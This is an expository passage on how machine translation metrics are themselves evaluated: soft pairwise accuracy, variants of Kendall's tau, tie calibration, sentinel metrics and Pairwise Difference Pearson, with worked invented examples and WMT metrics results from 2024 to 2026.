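Systems are often nearly tied. Mathur and colleagues compared differences in metric scores with differences in human scores for 1,362 pairs of systems from 2019. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, human scores showed no significant difference in more than half of the cases. Human scores did differ significantly in half of the cases where BLEU showed no significant difference. Developers who follow good practice test for significance before acting on a metric, and Thompson and colleagues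 argue that a meta-metric should take this into account.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) compares two p-values for each pair of systems, one from the human scores and one from the metric's scores. Both come from a paired permutation test, which estimates how often a lead at least as large as the observed one would arise if the two systems were equally good.

For example, A's human scores minus B's are 10, 0, 20 and −10 on the four inputs, a total of 20. If the systems were equally good, it would not matter which of an input's two translations was labelled A. Swapping the labels on an input reverses the sign of its difference. There are 16 ways to swap or keep the labels on four inputs, and six of them give a total of 20 or more, so p = 6/16 = .375. A's average lead of 5 points could easily be luck. Real tests have too many combinations to list, so Thompson and colleagues try 1,000 random ones.

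This p-value is one-sided, so it shows direction as well as strength. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly ahead, a value near 1 that the second is, and a value near .5 that the scores don't separate them. SPA is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

1 − | p(human) − p(metric) |

Suppose that A, B and C had translated a few hundred inputs and the tests had given these invented p-values.

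| Pair | p from human scores | p from metric scores | 1 − difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | .30 | .80 | 0.50 |
| A and C | .01 | .02 | 0.99 |
| B and C | .02 | .02 | 1.00 |

SPA is the average, 2.49 / 3 = 0.83, compared with a pairwise accuracy of 0.67. The metric has A and B in the wrong order, but neither its scores nor the human scores separate them clearly, so it gets half credit for that pair. If the metric had put B clearly ahead, with a p-value of .99, the credit for the pair would fall to 0.31 and SPA to 0.77. SPA also falls when the metric has the right order but separates two systems more clearly than the human scores do. With a p-value of .01, the metric would put A clearly ahead of B and its pairwise accuracy would be perfect, but SPA would be only 0.90.

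SPA limits the effect of outliers, because a p-value can't go below 0 or above 1 however bad a system is. The organisers of the 2024 test still removed one system, MSLC, whose average MQM score for English into German was −13.46, compared with −5.07 for the next worst system. An outlier can no longer create a high correlation by itself, but it still adds easy pairs that nearly every metric gets right.

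SPA also depends on the amount of text, so the same metric can get a different SPA on a longer test set even when the systems are the same. As the number of segments grows, even a small real difference between systems eventually becomes significant, the p-values move towards 0 or 1, and SPA approaches plain pairwise accuracy.

Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six sets of MQM ratings from WMT 2022 and 2023. They had no independent way of knowing which metrics were best, so they looked at how stable the results were. When they removed systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy. When they reduced the number of segments, the two metrics they examined had narrower confidence intervals under SPA. SPA is therefore less noisy, but a stable statistic could still rank metrics by the wrong quality.

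WMT's 2024 test used SPA at the system level and dropped Pearson correlation entirely. Freitag and colleagues explain that people use metrics to rank systems or translations much more often than to predict the exact score a person would give. The speech-translation conference IWSLT has also adopted SPA at the system level in its Speech Translation Metrics track.

### Ranking the metrics

A metric with an SPA of 0.84 may score higher than one with 0.83 only by chance. To test this, the WMT organisers randomly swap scores between the two metrics 1,000 times and recalculate the difference in SPA each time. They treat the original difference as significant if fewer than 5% of the random differences are at least as large.

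They then turn these results into ranks, starting with the highest-scoring metric and working down. Every metric gets rank 1 until one differs significantly from a metric above it. That metric starts rank 2, and so on. This procedure is simple, but it can give different ranks to metrics that don't differ significantly. Suppose that metrics P, Q and R score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and that only the difference between P and R is significant. P and Q share rank 1 and R gets rank 2, although the difference between Q and R isn't significant.

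Pairwise accuracy makes it especially hard to separate metrics because it can take so few values. The 2022 English–German test had 14 systems and hence 91 pairs, so a metric's accuracy could take only 92 values. The 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had only 11 different accuracies, and five metrics shared the same one. SPA gave each of the 21 a different value. With SPA, 163 of the 210 comparisons between metrics showed significant differences, against 108 with pairwise accuracy, and the metrics fell into eight ranks instead of five. Over the six data sets, SPA gave 31% more significant differences on average and 40% more ranks.

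Those 91 pairs also contain less evidence than 91 separate tests would. If they were independent, a metric with an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. But each system appears in 13 pairs, so badly misjudging one system could lower a metric's accuracy by up to 14 points. With only three systems, one misjudged system could affect two of the three pairs. Adding segments makes each system's average more precise but does not add new kinds of systems, so even with thousands of judgments, it remains very uncertain how a metric would do on other systems.

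The significance tests that Thompson and colleagues used to compare SPA with pairwise accuracy are limited for the same reason. They resampled the inputs but kept the systems fixed, so the extra significant differences found with SPA only show how metrics would compare on more text from the same systems. WMT's test varies both the inputs and the systems.

Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison on the much broader WMT data of 2025, using 45 metrics and the 14 language pairs with available references. They wanted to know whether SPA was the reason simple overlap metrics had done unexpectedly well that year. The two statistics gave very similar results, so SPA was not the reason. GPT-4.1, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.849 on both, and for most metrics the difference was below 0.01. The largest difference was 0.033, for a metric deliberately limited to the source text.

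However, SPA sorted the metrics into 20 ranks and pairwise accuracy into only 10. Under pairwise accuracy, chrF and BLEU shared third place with scores of 0.783 and 0.767. Their SPA scores, 0.789 and 0.770, were hardly further apart, but chrF ranked fourth and BLEU sixth. So the choice of statistic has little effect on how good a metric appears but a large effect on which differences the organisers report as real.

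Neither statistic corrects for an unbalanced choice of systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a choice can favour metrics that are more sensitive to meaning than to fluency.

### Scores that aren't averages

SPA's permutation test assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores. This is true of many neural metrics but not of BLEU, which adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing. An invented example, using a simplified BLEU that counts only single words, shows why the difference matters. Two systems each translate a long sentence into 20 words and a short one into 4.

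| System | Matches in the long sentence | Matches in the short sentence | Average of the two shares | Share of all 24 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 of 20 | 4 of 4 | .75 | .58 |
| E | 14 of 20 | 2 of 4 | .60 | .67 |

D scores higher if the two sentences count equally, but E scores higher if every word counts equally. BLEU also counts longer word sequences and penalises translations that are too short, but it pools its counts across sentences in the same way.

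An exact test would recalculate BLEU from the pooled counts after every random swap. Thompson and colleagues averaged sentence-level BLEU and chrF scores instead for simplicity, and WMT does the same to save computing time. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is "technically incorrect" for BLEU, chrF and several submitted metrics. Pairwise accuracy needs no resampling, so it can use the proper system-level scores. In 2025 the two statistics differed by only 0.003 for BLEU and 0.006 for chrF, no more than for many other metrics, so averaging probably did little harm that year. For metrics that give one score to a whole paragraph or a window of several sentences, the test has to swap paragraphs or windows instead of single segments.

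## Testing a metric on single translations

A metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable on single translations, because averaging cancels many of its errors. Suppose one system's translations are all 5 points better than another's on a 100-point scale, and each metric score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On any one input, the metric will score the better translation higher only 57% of the time. Averaging over 400 inputs reduces the standard deviation of the error to 1 point, and the metric then ranks the better system first more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that repeat across inputs, such as when a metric always overrates one system's style.

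Lavie and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on whole systems at WMT 2025 but only 0.489 on single translations. *DiscoX* (2025), a benchmark for translating long specialist texts, shows a similar gap for its own LLM-based metric, which agreed with people on 85% of comparisons between systems and 55.6% of comparisons between single translations. The two levels aren't strictly comparable, because people often give two translations the same score but hardly ever give two systems the same average. On single translations, the metric therefore also has to predict ties.

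A metric's accuracy on single translations matters when developers use it to choose among several translations of a sentence produced by the same system. They may keep the chosen translation as the final output or use it to train the system further. Freitag and colleagues designed the single-translation part of WMT's 2024 test around this use.

### Which scores to compare

There are three ways to choose the pairs of scores for such a test, and each measures something different. The last column shows each one applied to the invented table of systems A, B and C. A pair counts as correct if the metric and people put it in the same order or both score it as a tie.

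| Grouping | What it compares | Question it answers | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | Every output with every other output | Can the metric tell good outputs from bad ones, whatever the input? | 46 of 66 (70%) |
| By system | One system's outputs for different inputs, averaged over systems | Can the metric tell which inputs a system handled well? | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| By input | Different systems' outputs for the same input, averaged over inputs | Can the metric pick the best of several answers to the same input? | 7 of 12 (58%) |

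The metric looks better or worse on the same 24 scores depending on how they are grouped. WMT mostly grouped scores by input in its early years, put them all together in 2021, and used all three methods in 2022.

### Kendall's tau and ties

For years, WMT's main statistic for single translations was Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is pairwise accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It depends on S, the number of pairs that the metric and human scores rank in the same order, and O, the number they rank in opposite orders. A pair can also be tied only in the human scores (Tₕ), only in the metric scores (Tₘ), or in both (Tₕₘ).

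Ties are very common in MQM scores because each score adds up a few fixed penalties. Deutsch and colleagues counted ties between pairs of translations of the same input in the 2022 English–German data. Human scores were tied for 53% of the pairs, and in 40% of all pairs neither translation had an error. Metric-X, a neural metric trained on human scores, tied only 0.7% of the pairs because its scores have many decimal places. Metrics with few possible scores tied far more, with 72% for MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up penalties, and 70% for GEMBA with GPT-4.

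WMT has used four versions of tau, which differ in how they treat ties. An example from the same paper shows what they have in common. People give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric V gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Metric W gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets six pairs wrong, all of which people had tied.

| Version of tau | Years at WMT | Metric V | Metric W |
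|---|---|---|---|
| (S − O − Tₘ) / (S + O + Tₘ) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | .78 | 1.00 |
| (S − O) / (S + O) | 2013 | .78 | 1.00 |
| (S − O) / (S + O + Tₘ) | 2014–2016 | .78 | 1.00 |
| (S − O) / √((S + O + Tₕ) × (S + O + Tₘ)) | 2021–2022 | .78 | .77 |

Three versions give W a perfect score, and the fourth gives the two metrics nearly the same score. None of the formulas includes Tₕₘ, so a metric gets no credit for giving equal scores to two translations that humans rated equally. The first three exclude human ties. Excluding them made some sense when human scores were so noisy that a tie or a small difference meant little. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties between professional MQM ratings are much more trustworthy.

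The 2021 version also has a loophole. If a metric gives every translation of an input the same score, tau for that input is 0 divided by 0, and in practice the input is left out of the average. A metric could therefore raise its result by giving equal scores wherever the translations are hard to tell apart. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few coarse steps, its tau rose considerably. Dropped inputs had already affected the 2022 results, in which MaTESe seemed to beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270. MaTESe's average covered 773 inputs, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 inputs, Metric-X scored 0.296.

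### Giving credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues replaced tau with a form of pairwise accuracy that includes ties:

accuracy = (S + Tₕₘ) / (S + O + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

This is the number of correctly ordered pairs plus the number of correctly predicted ties, divided by the total number of pairs. V scores 14/15, or .93, and W scores 9/15, or .60. The result is always defined, so no input is excluded.

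On its own, the formula is unfair to metrics like Metric-X, which almost never give two translations the same score and so can rarely predict a tie. Tie calibration deals with this by treating small differences between metric scores as ties. It tries every score difference in the data as a threshold and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

In the invented table, grouped by input, a threshold of .10 changes the result for three of the 12 pairs.

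| Pair | People | Metric | Exact scores | Differences up to .10 count as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, A and B | A ahead by 10 | B ahead by .10 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Input 2, A and B | Tie | B ahead by .10 | Wrong | Correct |
| Input 3, A and B | A ahead by 20 | Tie | Wrong | Wrong |
| Input 3, A and C | A ahead by 20 | A ahead by .10 | Correct | Wrong |
| Input 3, B and C | Tie | B ahead by .10 | Wrong | Correct |
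| Input 4, A and B | B ahead by 10 | Tie | Wrong | Wrong |
| Other six pairs | C behind | C behind by .20 or more | 6 correct | 6 correct |
| **Total** | | | **7 of 12** | **8 of 12** |

The metric gains two correct ties and loses one correct order, so its accuracy rises from .58 to .67. A threshold of .20 would turn two more correct orders into ties and lower the accuracy to .50, so the calibrated threshold is .10.

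The threshold applies to pairs, so two translations that are each tied with a third may not be tied with each other. With a threshold of 1, scores of 1 and 2 are tied, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not. Calibration also assumes that a given difference in scores means the same at the top of a metric's scale as at the bottom. In practice, most of the new ties are at the top. For Metric-X on Chinese–English, they fell mainly between high-scoring translations, which people had often marked as free of errors.

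With calibration, testing whether one metric is significantly better than another takes a lot of computation, because every random swap of scores would need a new threshold. Freitag and colleagues instead find each metric's threshold once, mark every pair as right or wrong, and swap those marks between the two metrics.

### How the ranking of metrics changed

Deutsch and colleagues compared the statistics, grouped by input, on 18 metrics for English–German translation in 2022. One metric was a dummy that gave every translation the same score. The table shows how six of the 18 ranked.

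| Metric | Pairs it tied | Tau, 2021–2022 version | Tau, 2017–2020 version | Tie-calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4th | 1st | 1st (.605) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5th | 2nd | 3rd (.594) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2nd | 16th | 4th (.582) |
| GEMBA, GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1st | 15th | 6th (.573) |
| GEMBA, GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 8th | 14th | 15th (.545) |
| Dummy | 100% | 17th | 18th | 18th (.534) |

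GEMBA with GPT-4 was either the best metric or one of the worst, depending on which version of tau WMT used. The older version counts every metric tie as a mistake, so picking a winner at random scores better on average than a tie. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random raised its result from −0.459 to about 0.15, although this added no information about quality. Doing the same for COMET-22 changed its result by only about 0.005.

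Tie-calibrated accuracy has a narrow range on data like these. The dummy scored .534 because people had tied 53% of the pairs, and the best metric scored only seven points higher. COMET-22 was also much better at predicting ties than at ordering pairs people had not tied. A score of about .6 therefore doesn't mean that a metric picks the better of two unequal translations 60% of the time.

Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no way to prove that their method is fairer. They argue instead that it avoids the known faults of tau and gives plausible rankings.

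### Metrics that can't see what they are scoring

Researchers can also check a statistic by applying it to a metric that ought to fail. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, built three such "sentinel" metrics. They trained the same kind of neural network on WMT's human scores from 2017 to 2022, but gave one version only the source text, one only the reference, and one only the translation. The first two don't have the translation they are scoring as input, so a good result for either means that something is wrong with the test.

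The researchers added the sentinels to the 2023 WMT metrics test. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores for Chinese–English under the three groupings. XCOMET-Ensemble is a neural metric trained on human scores, and GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to find errors.

| Metric | All together | By system | By input |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | .650 | .610 | .421 |
| Sentinel, translation only | .580 | .578 | .201 |
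| Sentinel, source only | .540 | .561 | .000 |
| Sentinel, reference only | .506 | .525 | .000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | .449 | .378 | .434 |
| COMET | .396 | .345 | .364 |
| BLEU | .119 | .093 | .208 |

When all scores were pooled, the source-only sentinel beat COMET and GEMBA-MQM because some texts are harder to translate than others. Long sentences, for example, tend to contain more errors, so a metric that gives every translation of a long sentence a low score will agree with human scores fairly often. Grouping by system has the same flaw, since it also compares translations of different texts. WMT's official 2023 ranking included Pearson correlations over pooled scores, so a metric's rank depended partly on how well it detected difficult inputs.

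Grouping by input removes this advantage. All translations of an input have the same source and reference, so the source-only and reference-only sentinels give them the same score and can't rank them. GEMBA-MQM rose from a tie for seventh place, when all scores were pooled, to a tie for first. GEMBA-MQM uses GPT-4, which wasn't trained on WMT's human scores, so it had less opportunity to learn which inputs tend to get low scores.

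Perrella and colleagues suspect that leading metrics have learned the same shortcut as the sentinels. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated at 0.750 with those of the source-only sentinel, higher than their correlation with human scores. It almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although people had rated many of those perfect or nearly perfect. A good metric should correlate with the sentinel to some extent, because human scores do, at 0.540. XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation is well above that, but noise in the human scores could account for part of the gap, and the two metrics share much of their training data and design.

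Grouping by input can't show whether a metric recognises a bad translation when there is nothing to compare it with, which matters to someone deciding whether a single translation is fit to publish. Each comparison also covers only as many translations as there are systems. Grouping only partly controls for the translation-only sentinel, because its scores can still differ between translations of the same text.

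WMT has included sentinels in its own tests since 2024. In 2025, on the 14 language pairs with references, the sentinels had these scores:

| Sentinel | Single translations (tie-calibrated accuracy) | Whole systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| Source only | 0.193 | 0.509 |

The source-only sentinel gives both translations in every pair the same score when translations are grouped by input, so its 0.193 is the share of pairs that people rated as ties. Its 0.509 on whole systems is about what a metric with no useful information would get.

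In the test of single translations, the translation-only sentinel scored higher than all 12 general-purpose LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 with 0.489, even though the judges could read the source text. Lavie and colleagues report that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should, which is too favorable a description of this test. The sentinel deserves some credit because fluency is part of quality. But it can't detect whether a fluent translation keeps the source's meaning, and it is hard to believe that it judges translations better than GPT-4.1.

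### Objections to tie calibration

Calibration may have contributed to the judges' poor results, because it can add ties to a metric's scores but can't remove any. A metric with finely graded scores can be adjusted to produce many ties or almost none, while one that gives only a few different scores keeps all the ties it started with.

Perrella and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding random numbers to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe. The numbers were small enough to break ties at random without reversing the order of any two different scores. A fair test should not rate the altered metrics above the originals, but the altered versions scored much higher on Chinese–English data from which the researchers had removed many of the human ties. If no human ties had remained, then with the added noise, GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and without it, second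 to last.

The invented table shows why noise helps. The metric tied A and B on inputs 3 and 4, where people preferred one of them, so it got no credit for either pair. Breaking each tie at random would get one of the two pairs right on average and raise the accuracy from 7/12 to 8/12, as much as calibration did.

At WMT 2025, human raters gave equal scores to only about 19% of pairs, while LLM judges tend to give many equal scores. Perrella and colleagues found the bias under these conditions, but nobody has measured how much it lowered the judges' results that year.

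One remedy would be to choose the threshold on separate data. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with the neural metric BLEURT-20, using ratings from 2021 and 2022. For English–German, using one year's threshold on the other year's data changed the accuracy by about 2%. For Chinese–English, this didn't work well, probably because people had given equal ratings to 23% of the pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. They concluded that choosing the threshold on the test data is still fair, since every metric gets its best possible threshold. The noise experiment undermines this argument, because the best threshold helps some metrics much more than others.

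Perrella and colleagues found that separate data didn't solve the problem either, because finely graded metrics were at a disadvantage instead when the share of ties differed between the separate data and the test. They still prefer separate data, because the threshold then can't fit the test's own ties exactly, but they make no firm recommendation.

WMT adopted their advice to group by input and kept calibrating ties on the test data. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, also used the accuracy measure to choose a metric, with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. LLM judges did better than the neural metric xCOMET and an overlap metric. The report presents this as confirming the WMT 2025 results, but at WMT the LLM judges did well only on whole systems.

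Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), one of whom co-invented tie calibration, also object in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that the accuracy formula ignores the size of differences, so a misplaced comma can count as much as a mistranslated sentence. They tested this on the 2024 English–German data with artificial metrics that each detected one type of error perfectly. The punctuation detector ranked third of 23 in accuracy, although punctuation errors accounted for under 1% of the total penalty. There were nearly 1,900 punctuation errors, enough to break many ties.

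Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for every pair of translations of the same input, then calculates one Pearson correlation over all the pairs. PDP is 0.80 on the invented table because the biggest differences all involve C and the metric gets those right. On the 2024 English–German data, PDP moved the translation-only sentinel from 6th place to 16th of 26. The sentinel also fell from 12th to 21st for Japanese–Chinese, but it rose from 10th to 7th for English–Spanish, where people had given equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs. PDP also brings back Pearson's sensitivity to outliers.

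Dilanni and Deutsch also treated human scores as metric scores. Annotators had rated the 2023 English–German translations three times. When the second and third sets of ratings were used to predict the first, they ranked fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy, behind several metrics, but first and second under PDP. They count this in PDP's favour because they assume that people judge translations better than metrics do. But a metric trained on many annotators' scores could predict one annotator's ratings better than another annotator would, because its training averages out individual habits.

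Noise in human scores matters more when a metric is tested on single translations than on whole systems. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) examined metrics on subject areas outside their training data. The metrics' agreement with people on single segments reached 0.69 and seemed robust, but most of this robustness disappeared once the analysis accounted for disagreement among annotators. The paper therefore recommends comparing metrics against the level of agreement among annotators. Averaging several annotations per segment raised that agreement by up to 0.11.

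## What the yearly tests of translation metrics have found

In WMT's 2026 metrics test, presented in Budapest at the end of October, prompted large language models agreed most closely with human judgments, both on whole systems and on single translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reproduces ten of the results. A year earlier, LLM judges led only on whole systems, and much older formulas that compare a translation's wording with a reference translation beat them on single translations. For several years before that, the strongest metrics were neural models trained on human ratings. Each kind of metric computes its score differently and makes different mistakes.

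### How each kind of metric computes a score

BLEU measures what share of a translation's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the translation is too short. Suppose the reference for the German sentence about the postponed meeting is "The meeting was postponed to Thursday because the director is ill." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, two possible translations get these scores:

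| Translation | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed to Tuesday because the director are ill | 9/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0.48 |
| They moved the meeting to Thursday as the director is sick | 7/11 | 4/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The second translation is correct, and the first gives the wrong day for the meeting. In practice, BLEU programs replace a zero count with a small number, which would raise the second score to about 0.2, still below the first.

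The formula chrF compares sequences of up to six characters instead of words. It gives partial credit when a translation has the right word with a different ending, which helps in languages whose words take many endings.

BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare the meanings of words instead of their spellings. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. BERTScore matches every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Sick" therefore scores high against "ill", though "Tuesday" may score nearly as high against "Thursday". YiSi-1 works similarly but gives more weight to rare words.

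Trained metrics learn how to score translations from past human ratings. COMET-22 computes embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference, and a neural network turns them into a score. Its developers trained the network to predict direct assessment ratings, mostly from WMT 2017 to 2019. MetricX-25 is a version of Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Because some of those ratings are direct assessments and others are MQM scores, its input includes a label for the type of score to predict.

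These metrics could be built only because earlier meta-evaluation data were public. WMT offers developers its human rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 to 2022, MQM ratings from 2020 to 2024 and ESA ratings from 2025. People made these judgments to compare systems and test metrics, and each year's judgments then became training data for later metrics. Languages that WMT has never covered have no such data.

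Quality estimation metrics, which score translations without a reference, can be trained the same way. CometKiwi-22 was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22 but compares the translation only with the source. UvA-MT, a 2025 entry, uses no ratings. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to the translation, on the assumption that a good translation is a likely one.

Prompted models get instructions instead of training on ratings. GEMBA-v2 prompts GPT-4.1 mini for a judgment, and another 2025 entry has its model grade seven aspects of a translation from 0 to 10 before giving an overall score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a deliberately simple entry to the 2026 test. They asked GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, to score each segment without listing errors or justifying the score. They sent up to 20 segments at a time to save money. Scoring the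 whole test set took 68.2 million input tokens (pieces of words) and 10.7 million output tokens.

### How trained metrics displaced BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002 and stayed in general use for about two decades, although other metrics already agreed better with human judgments in parts of WMT's 2007 test. Neural metrics were outperforming it by 2019, and a large set of human judgments collected by Microsoft confirmed this in 2021. The title of the organisers' report on the 2022 test includes the words "Stop Using BLEU".

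Much of this evidence came from a few language pairs with plenty of data, and the 2024 test covered only three.

### The 2026 results

The scores in *Hy-MT3* are averages over the eight language pairs that WMT asked teams to prioritise, including English into Egyptian Arabic, Icelandic and Northern Sámi. For single translations, WMT used Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) instead of tie-calibrated accuracy. PDP takes the size of differences into account.

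| Metric | Kind | Single translations (PDP) | Whole systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted model | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted model | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10 | Combination of models | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | Overlap | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained | 0.540 | 0.822 |
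| gemba-poly | Prompted model (Llama 3.3) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than the older metrics on single translations, even though neither used a reference. On whole systems, their lead over chrF was only about three points. Gemba-poly, which prompts an older and weaker model, did worse than chrF at both levels, although *Hy-MT3* concludes from the same table that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics. Tencent's own metric, TransRubric, has Gemini 3.6 Flash check a translation against a list of error types. It scored 0.744 and 0.920, so the list added very little to what the model could already do.

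In 2026, WMT also changed its references. Professionals had previously translated the source texts from scratch, but the 2026 references were either machine translations that people had corrected or translations that software had generated and selected. Such a reference probably shares wording with the output of the system that drafted it, which could give that system an unfair advantage under BLEU or chrF. The prompted models that led the test aren't affected because they don't use references.

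### The 2025 results

The 2025 test had 16 language pairs and 48 metrics. Twelve of the metrics were general-purpose language models that the organisers ran with the same prompt. The table gives the averages Lavie and colleagues reported over the 14 pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Kind | Whole systems (SPA) | Single translations (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
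| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | Prompted reasoning model | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted model | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |
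| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Three years after "Stop Using BLEU" was published, BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels. CometKiwi-22 did worse than the sentinel metric that is given only the translation. TASER-Ref, which has OpenAI's reasoning model o3 assess the translation using a reference, had the best overall result. Without the reference, its accuracy on single translations was five points lower.

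The organisers suggest several reasons for the surprising order. They had chosen source texts that were hard to translate, and the segments were long paragraphs, so each language pair had fewer of them. The languages and the quality of the translations also varied much more than before.

Trained metrics may do worse on longer texts because most of the ratings they learned from were for single sentences. One entry, SEGALE-QE, split the paragraphs into sentences, matched them with the source and scored each with a version of MetricX. It got 0.654 on systems and 0.509 on single translations, slightly below the 0.681 and 0.524 of the MetricX-25 version that also works without references. This is only weak evidence against length being a problem, because mistakes in matching sentences may have cancelled out any benefit from splitting.

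Some translation systems had probably been tuned to metrics like COMET. Leaving those systems out raised COMET-22's system-level score from 0.709 to 0.770, still below chrF's 0.786. Tuning therefore accounts for much of the gap at the system level, but the analysis did not cover single translations.

Lavie and colleagues also looked at the quality of the references. They compared five language pairs in which annotators had ranked the reference alone in first place with three in which it ranked around the middle. With the weaker references, YiSi-1's score on whole systems was 0.163 lower and chrF's was 0.152 lower, but COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. Several small LLM judges scored much higher in the group with weaker references, and Command R7B gained 0.201. The organisers expected metrics that don't use references to do better than the others in this group, but weaker references can't explain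 why those metrics' own scores rose. The two groups of languages must also differ in some other way. The first includes Estonian and Icelandic and the second Russian and Chinese, which small models probably handle better.

Nobody has fully explained why the overlap formulas led on single translations. Part of the reason may be that LLM judges tend to give equal scores, which tie calibration penalizes. The 2026 results fit this explanation, since prompted models took the lead once WMT used a statistic without tie calibration, but the models, languages, references and annotation protocol had also changed. Calculating PDP for the 2025 entries would be a better check, and the required outputs, human ratings and metric scores are all public.

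Lavie and colleagues estimated how much two systems' metric scores must differ for an 80% chance that their human scores also differ significantly. The difference is 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points is usually enough to pass BLEU's own significance test, so a difference of one or two points can be statistically significant even when annotators see no clear difference.

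### Languages, dialects and failed translations

Averages over many languages hide cases where metrics fail completely. Some translation systems in 2025 wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers tested whether metrics could identify translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100.

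They measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged translations that had really failed) with recall (the share of failed translations that the metric flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 in percent. In the first row, a second annotator's scores take the place of a metric.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
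|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 86 | 78 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 74 | 39 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 73 | 61 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 49 | 37 | 42 | 15 | 13 |
| YiSi-1 | 79 | 47 | 43 | 43 | 18 | 11 |
| chrF | 80 | 17 | 36 | 41 | 17 | 9 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76 | 29 | 25 | 47 | 13 | 14 |
| Sentinel, source only | 76 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

The metrics' high scores in the Egyptian Arabic column are weak evidence that they work, because the source-only sentinel scored 76% without seeing any translations. If about 61% of the translations had failed, flagging every translation as a failure would give a precision of 0.61, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.76. Eighteen other metrics, including GEMBA-v2, also scored exactly 76%, so they were probably no better than a rule that rejects everything. GPT-4.1 scored 84%, which is closer to that rule's 76% than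 to the second annotator's 98%.

Egyptian Arabic has no official standard spelling, so a correct translation may be spelled differently from a correct reference. The 2025 scores can't distinguish these spelling differences from the more serious problem of systems writing the wrong variety of Arabic.

ChrF's result for Serbian is odd, because a translation in Latin letters should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. For Russian, the second annotator did no better than the source-only sentinel. Failures were rare in Russian and the annotators disagreed about which translations had failed, so the Russian results are weak evidence about the metrics. All the metrics' results are somewhat inflated, because the organisers gave each metric the cut-off score that worked best on the test data, which a developer without human ratings couldn't do.

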